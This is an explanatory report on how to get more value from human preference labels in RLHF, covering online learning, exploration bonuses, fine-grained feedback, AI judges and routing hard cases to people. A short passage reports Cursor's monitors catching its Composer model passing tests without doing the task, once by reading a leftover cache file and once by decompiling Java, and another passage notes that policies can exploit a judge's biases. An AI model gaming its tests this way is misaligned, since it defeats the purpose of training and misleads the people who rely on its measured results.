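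Batching also saves time because an algorithm can prepare the next set of questions while people answer the current one. But labels for the 50 highest-scoring pairs may all provide nearly the same information. Lin and colleagues address this by updating the record of covered directions after selecting each pair, before any answer arrives, so that the next pair has to add something different. Variety can make labelling harder, so some studies surveyed by Kaufmann and Weng make consecutive questions similar to reduce mental effort. A team could do both by choosing a varied batch and then sorting it by topic, so that a labeller finishes the questions on tax law before starting on poetry.

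## How many labels does learning during collection save?

Even well-chosen questions become less useful if the policy stays the same while people answer them. Online learning updates the policy during collection, so earlier labels improve the responses that people judge later. Estimates of the saving in labels range from a gain too small to distinguish from chance to a factor of a thousand, partly because researchers measure different things.

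### Two measures of learning speed

Write J(π) for the quantity RLHF maximises, a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty, and π* for the policy with the highest J. Sample complexity is the number of labels a method needs to find a policy with J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε, where ε is the shortfall a developer will accept. Regret adds up the shortfall over all T rounds of collection:

Regret(T) = sum over rounds t of [J(π*) − J(π_t)]

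Suppose the shortfall in round t is 1/√t. After 10,000 rounds the regret is about 200, or 0.02 per round on average. After a million rounds it is about 2,000, or 0.002 per round. With one label per round, halving the average shortfall takes four times as many labels, so the sample complexity of reaching an average shortfall of ε grows as 1/ε².

Low average regret guarantees that at least one policy from the run was good. But a run with high average regret can also end with an excellent policy, even after trying bad responses for weeks. Those bad responses matter little if only paid labellers see them, but they matter a lot in a product like Cursor Tab, where users see every version. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) uses a more lenient measure of regret, which counts only the response that the learned reward ranks highest. A policy that gives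 the best answer 90% of the time has some regret by the usual definition but none by this one.

### Why offline learning stalls

In the earlier legal example, only about 20 of 10,000 pairs contained a good answer. Another 10,000 pairs from the same model would add about 20 more.

Suppose the first 20 useful labels raise the share of good answers to 10%. About 1,900 of the next 10,000 pairs will then include at least one good answer, and about 100 of those will have two. People can start to choose between good answers, which the original model almost never produced in the same pair.

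Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Let C measure how poorly the starting model covers the best policy, and let ε be the error in the learned policy's weights. Ignoring constants, any method that uses only the starting model's responses needs C/ε² labels in the worst case. DPO that draws each batch from the latest policy needs C · ln(1/ε), provided each batch is larger than a threshold set by C. If C is 1,000 and the target error is 0.1, the formulas give 100,000 labels offline and 2,300 online. Halving the target error to 0.05 raises these to 400,000 and 3,000.

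The logarithmic formula can't hold for arbitrarily small errors if batches stay the same size, because people's answers are noisy and averaging out the noise takes about 1/ε² labels even with perfect coverage. The formula is useful when poor coverage is the main obstacle, as in the legal example.

### The 2024 comparison of online and offline methods

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the best-known early comparison of online and offline training, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained policies with 770 million parameters on four public datasets, which covered helpfulness, harmlessness, summaries and chatbot comparisons. A model with 11 billion parameters provided the preference labels in place of people and later judged the results. Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four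 datasets, and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and chatbot comparisons.

Both methods in this experiment started from the same labels, which all existed before training began. The offline method trained the policy on them directly. The online method used them to train a preference model, which then judged fresh responses from the policy. The comparison shows that a developer can get more from a fixed set of labels by generating new responses during training, but it doesn't show how many labels online learning saves.

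Better coverage did not fully explain the advantage of online training. Tang and colleagues saved every response from an online run, along with the preference model's judgements, then shuffled the data and trained a new policy on it. Although it saw the same examples, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm. The order seems to matter because each example corrects what the policy is doing at that moment. A dataset of excellent responses from the finished online policy barely helped a policy just starting to train.

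These were small models of an older type, and a model supplied all the preferences. But the result affects how we should read later claims. Reinforcement learning against a reward model already trains on fresh responses, so if an experiment uses this method as its offline baseline, any label savings must come from something other than training on fresh responses.

### Optimism about untried answers

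Drawing responses from the latest policy only helps if a good one turns up. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, construct a case with two possible responses in which the starting model almost never gives the better one. They prove that online DPO then has a fixed chance of remaining at least 1/8 short of the best policy until it has collected

½ · e^(1/(8β)) labels

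where β is the weight on the KL penalty. That is about 260 labels when β is 0.02, and 134,000 when β is 0.01. A smaller β allows the best policy to move further from the starting model, so it can depend on responses that the starting model hardly ever writes.

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism, which means treating an uncertain option as if it were as good as it could plausibly be. Suppose people prefer one style of answer 60% of the time, give or take 5 points, and a rarely tried style 50% of the time, give or take 20. The optimistic estimates are 65% and 70%, so the algorithm tries the rare style. The new labels shrink the margin of error for that style, and the algorithm keeps using it if it turns out to be better or goes back to the familiar style if it doesn't.

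Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, gets a similar effect without calculating any margins of error. In each round, people compare a response from the current policy with one from the starting model. Training then minimises

DPO loss on all labels so far + α · sum of log π(y_start)

where y_start stands for each response drawn from the starting model and α sets the strength of the bonus. The added term rewards the policy for making familiar responses less likely.

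The DPO equation for the reward, r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, shows why this counts as optimism. Its last term is the highest value of J that any policy could reach under that reward. If π falls for a familiar response while its reward stays the same, Z has to rise, so the policy now implies higher rewards for some other responses. When β is small, even a slight advantage in implied reward makes a rare response common. People will then see it often, and their labels will correct the implied reward if it was too high.

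The number of labels XPO is guaranteed to need grows as 1/ε² times a measure of how well the best possible set of responses could cover all the policies under consideration. That measure can be far smaller than C, which depends on the responses the starting model gives.

In a small test, Xie and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters for three rounds, with another model as the labeller. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, a harder chat test, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can vary by 3 or 4 points between runs that differ only in their random starting values, so these gains could be due to chance.

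### Why some bonuses explore the wrong answers

The 1/ε² in XPO's guarantee leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with R, the range of the rewards. The bound on the error contains e^(2R), so the bound on the number of labels contains e^(4R). With a reward gap of 3, at which people choose the better response 95% of the time, this factor is about 160,000. With a gap of 5, it is nearly 500 million. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that such clear preferences are common in practice. It gives an algorithm that avoids the exponential growth, which earlier researchers had suspected was impossible.

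Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that some of the earlier difficulty came from asking people to compare the wrong answers. In one example, A is the best of three answers, and an earlier method called VPO adds a bonus for uncertainty relative to A. If A hasn't yet come up, B and C might still be far better than A, so the policy favours both of them. People then compare B with C repeatedly, which reveals nothing about how either compares with A. Li and Yan prove that the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying 0.5 short of the best policy for ½ · e^(R/β) rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds if R/β is 10.

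XPO always compares new responses with the starting model's, and this can fail too. If the starting model nearly always writes something useless, a good answer and an excellent one will both beat it nearly every time, so the labels won't show which is better.

Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous version, so the standard of comparison rises as the policy improves. Their regret grows as

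T^((β+1)/(β+2))

multiplied by a polynomial in the other parameters, including the reward range and the number of possible answers. To their knowledge, it is the first method for online RLHF whose regret has no exponential dependence on any parameter. The cost is a slower rate when β is large. Ignoring constants, an average shortfall of 0.1 takes about 105 rounds when β is 0.02, but 1,000 when β is 1.

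Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a different fault in the theory behind several bonuses. These bonuses were meant to reward a high best-case value, but their definition included the KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards familiar responses. They proved that, with the usual KL penalty, adding such a bonus leads to the same policies as leaving it out. The versions used in practice, including XPO's, worked only because of approximations.

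The corrected bonus gave small improvements on ordinary prompts. With a Mistral model, the win rate over the starting model rose from 78.4% to between 79.7% and 81.0%, depending on the version. The bonus helped more on maths problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. After training on 12,000 of these, the model solved 28% to 29% of problems from a 2025 competition within 16 tries, compared with 23% after ordinary DPO. A program checked the answers, so this test used no human labels, but the results fit the theory's prediction that exploration helps most when good answers exist and the model rarely writes them.

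Bonuses can also be hard to estimate. Zhang and colleagues object that many bonuses depend on averages over everything the current policy might write, and that a few past labels give poor estimates of those averages.

### What the theorems assume

All of these guarantees assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the same true reward for everyone. Kim and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also assume that the reward is linear in known features. Xie and colleagues allow much more general models, but assume that the available policies include the optimal one and that training finds the exact global minimum of a loss with many local minima.

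Li and Yan's theorem covers a single question with a fixed list of possible answers. Their bound grows at least as fast as the square of the length of that list. For a language model, the list would include every possible string of text, so a bound polynomial in its length is no more practical than one exponential in a small number. A developer can use the theorems to understand which comparisons waste labels, but not to work out how many labels to buy.

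### Google DeepMind's large experiment

Asghari and colleagues measured the saving directly in a March 2026 study. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, after supervised fine-tuning but before any preference tuning. They had 200,000 training prompts on writing, coding, maths, science and other subjects, and kept another 1,000 for the final test. Simulated raters made one choice between two responses for each training prompt, in batches of 64. For each choice, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored both responses. The Bradley–Terry formula turned the scores into a probability, which the experiment used to draw the choice at random.

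They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Who writes the responses | Which pair the rater sees | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two at random | Once, after all the labels |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | Two at random | Every 400 batches, retrained from the start |
| Online | The current policy | Two at random out of 16 | After every batch |
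| Information-directed | The current policy | The two out of 16 that the reward models disagree about most | After every batch |

The last algorithm needed an ensemble of reward models, which Asghari and colleagues built by putting 100 small networks on top of one shared language model. This added well under 5% to the language model's size. Training 100 separate models of this size would have been far too expensive. Each network has a part that learns from the labels and a random part that never changes. The random parts make the networks' predictions differ until training on labels brings them into agreement.

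This rule produces questions worth answering. For example, a model wrote 16 answers when asked whether a comment about water in vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was two ways of saying "positive", while the pair with the most was "positive" and "neutral".

After each batch, training updates the reward model and then the policy. For a pair of responses Y and Y′, the update to the policy is

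(p − ½ + ε) · gradient of log π(Y)

minus a penalty for moving too fast, where p is the reward model's probability that a person prefers Y. Here ε is a small positive constant called the affirmative nudge and has nothing to do with the target error. Training uses every pair in both orders. If p is 0.7, then without the nudge the better response gets a push of +0.2 and the worse one a push of −0.2. With a nudge of 0.05 (an invented value), the pushes are +0.25 and −0.15.

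Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while during online training and then collapsed. Stopping early or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but gave a worse policy. Asghari and colleagues don't prove why the nudge works, but one plausible reason is that pushing a response's probability down moves that probability to other responses, possibly ones nobody has checked. The nudge makes the total push on each pair positive, so more of the probability stays on responses the policy has written.

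The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. Online learning with random pairs also did much better than offline training, so the saving came from both updating the policy during collection and choosing which pairs to label. Updating a policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, was not competitive.

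The online algorithms trained the policy on eight ordered pairs per label, and the offline algorithm trained it on two. But the information-directed algorithm matched offline training's result after about 160,000 pairs, compared with 400,000 for offline training, so more computation doesn't explain the saving in labels. The offline policy also trained on its own fresh responses, which means this saving is in addition to the advantage that Tang and colleagues found.

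### From ten times to a thousand times

Asghari and colleagues also project that their algorithm would do as well with 1 million labels as offline training with 1 billion. To get there, they fitted a curve to the win rate w of each algorithm after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

When n equals a, the policy wins half the time against the starting model. The number b sets how quickly its losses shrink after that. Two algorithms have the same win rate when

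(n_online / a_online)^(−b_online) = (n_offline / a_offline)^(−b_offline)

Solving for the offline labels gives

n_offline = a_offline · (n_online / a_online)^(b_online / b_offline)

The equivalent number of offline labels therefore grows as a power of the online number, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the two values of b. As online labels increase from 20,000 to 1 million, a factor of 50, the offline equivalent rises from 200,000 to 1 billion, a factor of 5,000. These round figures give a ratio of log 5,000 / log 50, or about 2.2.

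The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. In the next table, b_offline varies slightly, while the gain at 20,000 labels stays fixed at tenfold and b_online stays at 0.22, an invented value.

| b_offline | Ratio | Offline equivalent of 1 million online labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 2.75 | 9.4 billion | 9,400 times |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 1.1 billion | 1,100 times |
| 0.12 | 1.83 | 260 million | 260 times |

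Changing the slope of a nearly flat curve by 0.02 changes the estimated gain by a factor of four or more. If both methods' losses shrank at the same rate, the ratio would be 1 and the gain would stay at ten.

The shape of the curve is also an assumption. It lets both algorithms approach a win rate of 100%, which requires an ever-larger reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula. A model with 9 billion parameters may stop improving long before that, which would shrink the gain. Offline training might also level off at a win rate that the online policy exceeds, and then no number of offline labels would match it. The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold gain is a guess about what happens far outside the data. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice on each, while a million labels is five times that and a billion is 5,000 times.

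### Would the tenfold gain hold with people?

The most serious doubt concerns the simulated raters. The same Gemini-based model made the choices during training and scored the final policies. If it overrates confident or tidy answers, a policy that learns to exploit this bias will appear to have improved, and an algorithm that learns quickly from the rater's choices will also learn to exploit the bias quickly.

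Asghari and colleagues defend the simulator by arguing that Gemini 1.5 Pro is much larger than the models they trained, so its choices are too complex for the policy or the reward model to copy easily, as human choices may be. This is a good reason to prefer it to a small simulator, but it concerns only the complexity of the preferences. The simulated choices also follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the reward models assume, whereas human choices may not.

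Simulated raters are also always available, and they don't tire or misread the instructions. Kaufmann and colleagues consider them essential for testing because they make experiments cheap and comparisons fair, but say they can't replace tests with people. Some human failings would hurt both kinds of training, but others could do more damage online. For example, if one labeller with unusual taste handles several batches in a row, the policy moves towards that taste, and later labellers have to judge the responses it then produces.

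A developer could run a test with people without repeating the whole experiment, by showing them the two finished policies' answers to the 1,000 test prompts. At seven minutes per comparison and $15 an hour, this would cost about $1,750 in wages and measure the win rate to within about three percentage points. The test would show whether people agree that the policies are equally good, but not whether the algorithm could have learned as quickly from human labels.

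The gain also depends on the baseline. Few developers now collect 200,000 labels on one unchanging model. Many already update the model between rounds of collection, as in the periodic algorithm, which also beat offline training. For them, switching to updates after every batch would reduce the labels needed by less than a factor of ten.

Outside researchers would struggle to repeat the study exactly, because the prompts came from an internal collection and Asghari and colleagues state that they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. Related methods have had some success elsewhere. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) cites the Google DeepMind experiment but compares its own method with three others. The method collects a label only when an ensemble of reward models disagrees about which of 20 responses is best. For other prompts, the ensemble supplies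 the label, which is used to train the policy but not the ensemble, so that the reward models don't learn from their own predictions.

On two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, AERO beat the other three methods over 30,000 labels, though its lead over the strongest was small. This supports the general approach on much smaller models, but it doesn't address the main doubt, because a reward model again supplied the labels and scored the win rates.

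### Getting answers back in time

Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 involves about 312 updates. For each update, the team has to collect the answers, train both models and load the new policy before it can write the next questions. The project would take six years if a vendor delivered one batch a week, or ten months at one batch a day.

Learning during collection becomes feasible when labellers are on hand. Eight labellers who spend seven minutes on each comparison would finish a batch in 56 minutes and all 312 batches in about 36 working days. If they also had to wait 15 minutes for each update, their waiting time would add about $9,400 in wages at $15 an hour. The 180,000 labels saved would have cost $315,000 in wages. If the labels were ten-second judgements of images, saving the same number would save only $7,500, which may not cover the extra engineering.

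The labellers needn't wait at all if they can judge responses from a policy that is one batch old. Tang and colleagues found that slight shuffling did no harm, which suggests that using a slightly older policy would do little harm. Cursor already updates its Tab model every couple of hours, but it learns from millions of users' responses, and a labelling team would have to organise the same cycle around people's shifts.

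A developer who can't work this quickly might get much of the benefit from a few large rounds. Kim and colleagues describe a two-round design that mixes responses from the policy with others chosen in advance to cover every direction in the reward's features. In theory, two rounds are enough no matter how poorly the starting model covers the best policy, but the proof again assumes a linear reward and known features.

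## Can richer or machine-made feedback replace many simple judgements?

In the methods covered so far, the labeller usually just picks the better of two outputs. But someone who has spent seven minutes reading two answers also knows which sentence was wrong and what should have replaced it. A team can record this extra knowledge, or it can have a model make the routine comparisons and leave the difficult ones to people.

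### Marks on parts of an answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked workers to mark irrelevant phrases and false sentences in paragraph-long answers, and to note any missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The policy then earns or loses reward at the end of each phrase or sentence, as well as at the end of the answer. The reward at token t is

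r_t = sum over error types k of [w_k · R_k(segment ending at t)] − β log(π(token) / π_ref(token))

R_k is the score for error type k, and it counts only when a segment ends at t. The weight w_k sets how much that error type matters.

One example is the question "Does water boil quicker at high altitudes?" The policy wrongly answers that water takes longer to boil there, then correctly adds that it boils at a lower temperature. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer −0.35, which doesn't show which sentence was wrong. Separate reward models for relevance and accuracy give the first sentence +0.3 and −0.5, and the second +0.3 and +0.5.

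The policy trained on marked errors made fewer errors of every type than one trained on ordinary comparisons. In about six minutes per question, a worker could either mark the errors in one answer or compare four answers with one another, so a minute of marking improved the policy more than a minute of comparing. Workers also agreed more often about specific errors than about which answer was better.

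CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators mark the passages they disliked, about five per answer, and tick reasons from a list. The language model that had written the answer then improved it by rewriting one marked passage at a time. Each rewrite gave a training pair, with the new version as the chosen response and the previous version as the rejected one, so five marks gave five pairs without further human work.

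They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the results:

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating from people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and the fully rewritten one | 277 | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1,303 | 1634 |

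An Elo gap of 169 means people would prefer the model trained on every step to the one trained on ordinary choices about 73% of the time. With only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 81%.

Marking added only 9% to the annotators' time and raised their output from about 9 training pairs an hour to about 82. The number of pairs wasn't the main benefit, though, since the 277 full rewrites worked nearly as well as the 1,303 single steps. Choosing between two answers that a model wrote independently is hard because each usually has some strengths, but a rewritten answer differs from the original mainly where a person found a fault.

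The experiment didn't test whether the model could improve by rewriting its answers without human marks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the annotators. DPO can also fail on such similar pairs, because it controls only the difference between two probabilities and can let both fall. The model degenerated when CH-Wang and colleagues trained it with DPO on the single steps, so they used a loss designed for similar pairs instead.

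People can also edit answers. The original and edited versions make a training pair, and developers can fine-tune directly on the edited version. Editing takes longer, though. Wu and colleagues cite about 15 minutes for writing an answer to one of their questions, compared with six for marking errors. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project (2025) collected written feedback and edits from people and used this data to train one model to criticise answers and another to revise them. These models can then improve answers that no annotator has read.

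### Written hints for a coding agent

A coding agent may call hundreds of tools before it finishes a task. If one call fails because the tool doesn't exist, the final reward hardly changes. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct that one mistake:

1. Find the turn where the agent went wrong.
2. Insert a short hint there, such as a reminder of the available tools.
3. Run the same model with the hint and record the probabilities it gives to each next token.
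4. Train the model without the hint to match those probabilities, for that turn only.

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of calling the missing tool, but only a 1% chance when it sees a hint listing the available tools. Training moves the 40% towards 1%, so the model learns to avoid the mistake without the hint. The hint also shows which tools would have worked, which a low reward can't do.

Cursor used these hints for several behaviours, including coding style and communication, but hasn't published a separate measurement of how much they helped. Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. But Cursor also trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so its ranking is weak evidence of how much the hints helped.

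### Richer feedback on images

In 2023, Youwei Liang and colleagues at Google introduced a format in which people rate an image, select the words in the prompt that the image doesn't match, and point to the faulty areas. Their dataset, RichHF-18K, covers about 18,000 images. *Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) reports that Rapidata used the same format in 2025 to collect 1.5 million annotations from 152,684 people on 13,000 images.

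At least 20 people rated each image from 1 to 5 on each of style, coherence and match to the prompt. These ratings alone account for at least 780,000 annotations. For images with low ratings, people could tap up to three problem areas, and Rapidata blurred and averaged the taps into a heatmap. A heatmap can show that a hand is deformed, which a choice between two images can't. But some faults have no location to tap. One image had one cat too few and an extra dog, and most people tapped the dog because they couldn't tap a missing cat.

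More detailed feedback doesn't always make a better reward model. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on people's overall ratings of images with models that first predicted up to 12 separate qualities, such as brightness and distortion, then combined them. The model trained on overall ratings predicted people's judgements better, even with the same number of images. The comparison isn't entirely fair to detailed feedback, because other models had supplied the scores for the separate qualities.

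A second experiment by Collins and colleagues suggests why the extra detail didn't help. They artificially defined a good image by three known qualities. Training on those three worked better than training on the overall verdict alone. Adding other qualities helped little, and training only on the wrong ones did much worse. Detailed questions therefore help if they cover what people care about. CH-Wang and colleagues were more likely to cover this because they built their list of reasons from explanations annotators wrote in a pilot study.

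The time figures also differ between these projects:

| Feedback | Human time | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two long answers | 419 seconds | 1 training pair |
| The same choice, with marked passages | 455 seconds | About 10 training pairs |
| One overall question about two images | 53 seconds | 1 overall preference |
| Eight questions about separate qualities | 186 seconds | 8 detailed preferences |

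Marks add little work on long text because the annotator has already read it. Images take little time to look at, so each extra question adds proportionally more work. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, people were also unsure about many of the separate qualities. When asked which of two images was more disturbing, they couldn't decide 83% of the time.

### Judging by written principles

AI feedback replaces the labeller with a model. It began with Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. The "constitution" is a list of written principles, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer. The method works as follows:

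1. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The tuned model writes two answers to each of many prompts.
3. A judge model reads both answers and a principle, and gives a probability that each answer is better.
4. Developers use these judgements in place of human labels, and the rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

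People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) notes, and the model supplied only those for harmlessness.

The judge's probabilities can go straight into the training loss. If the judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, the loss is

−0.8 log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − 0.2 log σ(r(B) − r(A))

The loss is lowest when the reward gap is log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. Unlike a human choice, which records only the winner, this label also records how confident the judge was.

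Model judges' results depend on how developers ask the question. The judges often favour an answer because of its position, so developers present each pair in both orders and average the results. They can also have the judge score each answer separately. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B agreed with people's choices between Reddit summaries 79% of the time when it scored them separately, and 73% when it compared them directly. On harmlessness, the figures were 82% and 60%. People usually do better when they compare answers directly. The model's 79% on summaries is close to the 83% that a perfect judge would reach against one person's noisy choices.

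### Rubrics and automatic checks

A principle such as "be helpful" applies to every prompt, while a rubric lists what a good answer to one prompt, or one kind of prompt, should contain. For example, a housing lawyer's rubric might give 5 points for the correct notice period, 3 for mentioning the right to appeal, and 2 for plain language. The reward is the share of points earned, so an answer that omits only the right to appeal scores 0.7.

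If the lawyer takes 28 minutes to write the rubric, that is as long as four seven-minute comparisons would take. A model can then apply the rubric to thousands of answers to the same question. But the policy loses no reward for a fault the rubric doesn't cover, so an answer with an invented court case could still score 0.7.

Some teams therefore combine scores on specific criteria with an overall judgement. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators first score each answer separately on criteria such as factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the answers side by side. The reward uses both kinds of judgement.

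Rubrics haven't made ordinary reward models obsolete. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. The model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with 82.1 for a 72-billion-parameter rubric-based judge.

When a program can check the answer, developers may need no judge, and one human-written test can check any number of attempts. Cursor makes coding tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working program. Cursor's Composer model then has to rebuild the feature, and earns its reward by passing the tests that already existed.

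But a model can pass a test without doing the task. Using monitoring agents, Cursor found that Composer had once worked out the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another case, Composer had decompiled Java code to recover an interface it was supposed to reconstruct. Tests also couldn't measure whether anybody would enjoy a goldfish poem, though they could count its lines and check its rhymes.

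### Machine labels against human labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained the same 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on different sets of labels for the same pairs. The table gives each tuned policy's win rate against the model before preference tuning, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. RLTHF, in the last row, combines machine labels with a small number of human ones.

| Source of the labels | Chatbot answers | Reddit summaries |
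|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, as originally recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, after a reward model changed 20–25% of the labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

The headline comparison, between GPT-4o's labels and the changed labels, favours people by 6.5 points on chatbot answers. The gap between GPT-4o's labels and the labels people actually gave is only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance with 4,000 test prompts. On summaries there is practically no gap.

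For images, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Make Text-to-Image Generative Models Align Better*, used GPT-4V to make 1.2 million preference choices. They used these to train a reward model with the same design as ImageReward, which had learned from about 137,000 human choices. The new model predicted people's preferences better than ImageReward on all three human test sets, including ImageReward's own, where it scored 66.3% against 65.1%. Because it had nearly nine times as many labels, the result shows that many machine labels can replace a smaller number of human ones, but not that one machine label is as good as one human label.

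Liu and colleagues found a bigger advantage for people. Adding public preference data filtered by language models alone to a reward model's training set raised its average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while adding data filtered by people raised it by 2.3. However, these people had search engines and AI assistants, which made a large difference.

These experiments don't compare labels at equal cost, but we can estimate the difference in price. A model might read 4,000 tokens to compare two answers and write another 300 to explain its choice. At Cursor's prices for Composer 2.5, that costs about 0.3 cents, so the $1.75 for a seven-minute human comparison would buy roughly 600 machine judgements.

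Extra labels from a machine judge, like those from a human one, don't help with a mistake that the judge makes every time. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) formalizes the general rule that, on a fixed budget, a human preference label is worth buying when it adds enough information for its price, compared with an exact answer or a machine's guess.

### Sending the difficult cases to people

A team can combine machine and human labels in one dataset. RLTHF has GPT-4o label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. For each pair, it computes the reward of the response GPT-4o chose minus the reward of the one it rejected. A large positive gap suggests that the label fits the general pattern in the data. If the gap is close to zero or negative, GPT-4o may have made a mistake, so people check pairs from that range. When the gap is extremely negative, the method reverses the label without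 human review.

The reward model then retrains on the human labels and the most reliable machine labels, and the cycle repeats. With human labels for 6% of the chatbot data, agreement with the reference labels rose from 75% to 90%. The same cycle without human labels produced almost no improvement.

No new people took part in the experiment behind this apparently large saving. Each human label the method used was a stored one from the changed set. Xu and colleagues had made that set by training a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversing every training label that disagreed with it. So each label the method used already reflected what a model had learned from the other 94%, and real annotators would have given noisier answers.

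### AERO, step by step

AERO, the 2026 method introduced in the previous section, decides where to send each prompt while the policy is learning. Singhal and colleagues describe each round as follows:

1. The policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts.
2. Twenty small reward models, built on one shared language model, each vote for the best response.
3. AERO measures their disagreement with the vote entropy, −Σ p_j log p_j, where p_j is the share of votes for response j.
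4. It divides the prompts into a group with low disagreement and one with high disagreement.
5. For the second group, it asks the label source to compare one plausible favourite with the response whose reward, relative to that favourite, the models disagree about most.
6. For the first group, it takes the pair the ensemble is most confident about and uses the ensemble's own choice as a synthetic label.

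The entropy is zero if all 20 models vote for the same response, 0.33 if 18 choose one response and two choose another, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two.

To set the dividing line, AERO uses a method from image processing that maximises

w_low · w_high · (mean_low − mean_high)²

where w_low and w_high are the shares of prompts in the two groups. Suppose five prompts have entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Splitting them between 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.135, more than any other split, so AERO requests labels for the last two. It also drops pairs that the individual models consider close to a coin toss, since a label on those would teach little.

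Across three training runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, AERO requested 81,800 labels, while ordinary online DPO used 192,000 over the same number of rounds. AERO's closest predecessor, SEA, used 135,900. SEA, introduced in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), also mixes requested and synthetic labels but doesn't use disagreement to decide which prompts get which kind. On AlpacaEval 2, which has a separate judge, AERO matched or beat SEA on three models while using 30% to 40% fewer labels.

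Choosing prompts by disagreement did help. When Singhal and colleagues requested labels for the same share of prompts, chosen at random, the policy did worse at every label budget. But AERO's dividing line may send more prompts for labelling than necessary. In a single run that requested labels for only the 15% of prompts with the most disagreement, the policy did about as well with 10,400 labels as AERO did with about 27,000.

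These savings are in simulated labels, which came from a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question. Even so, the synthetic labels matched the reward model's labels on only 76% of the 6,381 pairs checked. The ensemble can agree on a label and still be wrong about a quarter of the time, and the policy learns from those wrong labels.

AERO also needs more computing, about 160 GPU-hours for the three runs compared with 67 for online DPO. The extra 93 GPU-hours replaced 110,200 labels. If each label had been a ten-second human judgement at $15 an hour, they would have cost about $4,600, so AERO would save money if a GPU-hour cost less than $49.

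### Objections to machine judges

The most serious objection is that the judge and the policy may make the same mistakes. If both learned a false medical claim from the same web pages, the judge will reward the policy for repeating it. Developers can reduce this risk by using judges from different companies. Xu and colleagues evaluated with Claude because GPT models had supplied the first labels, and Liu and colleagues combined several models' judgements. These methods remove some errors, but models trained on similar text will still share others. Checking the answer directly, such as by running the code or looking up the source, is safer than adding another model's judgement.

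Developers can only correct for biases they have thought to test for. They can, for example, swap the order of the answers and adjust for length. Better training data also makes reward models less sensitive to style. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, one 70-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 54% of the time, while Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model did so 86.5% of the time.

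A third worry is that minority preferences may be lost. These routing methods treat a label that doesn't fit the pattern as a probable mistake. RLTHF automatically reverses some of these labels, and Liu and colleagues did the same for an experimental version of their reward model. If 20% of people prefer blunt answers, their choices can look like errors and disappear from the data. Filtering for agreement has a similar effect even when people do all the labelling. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests when a chatbot should apply a user's preferences, kept only the cases on which three annotators agreed, excluding disputed ones such as whether unusual formatting suits a formal message.

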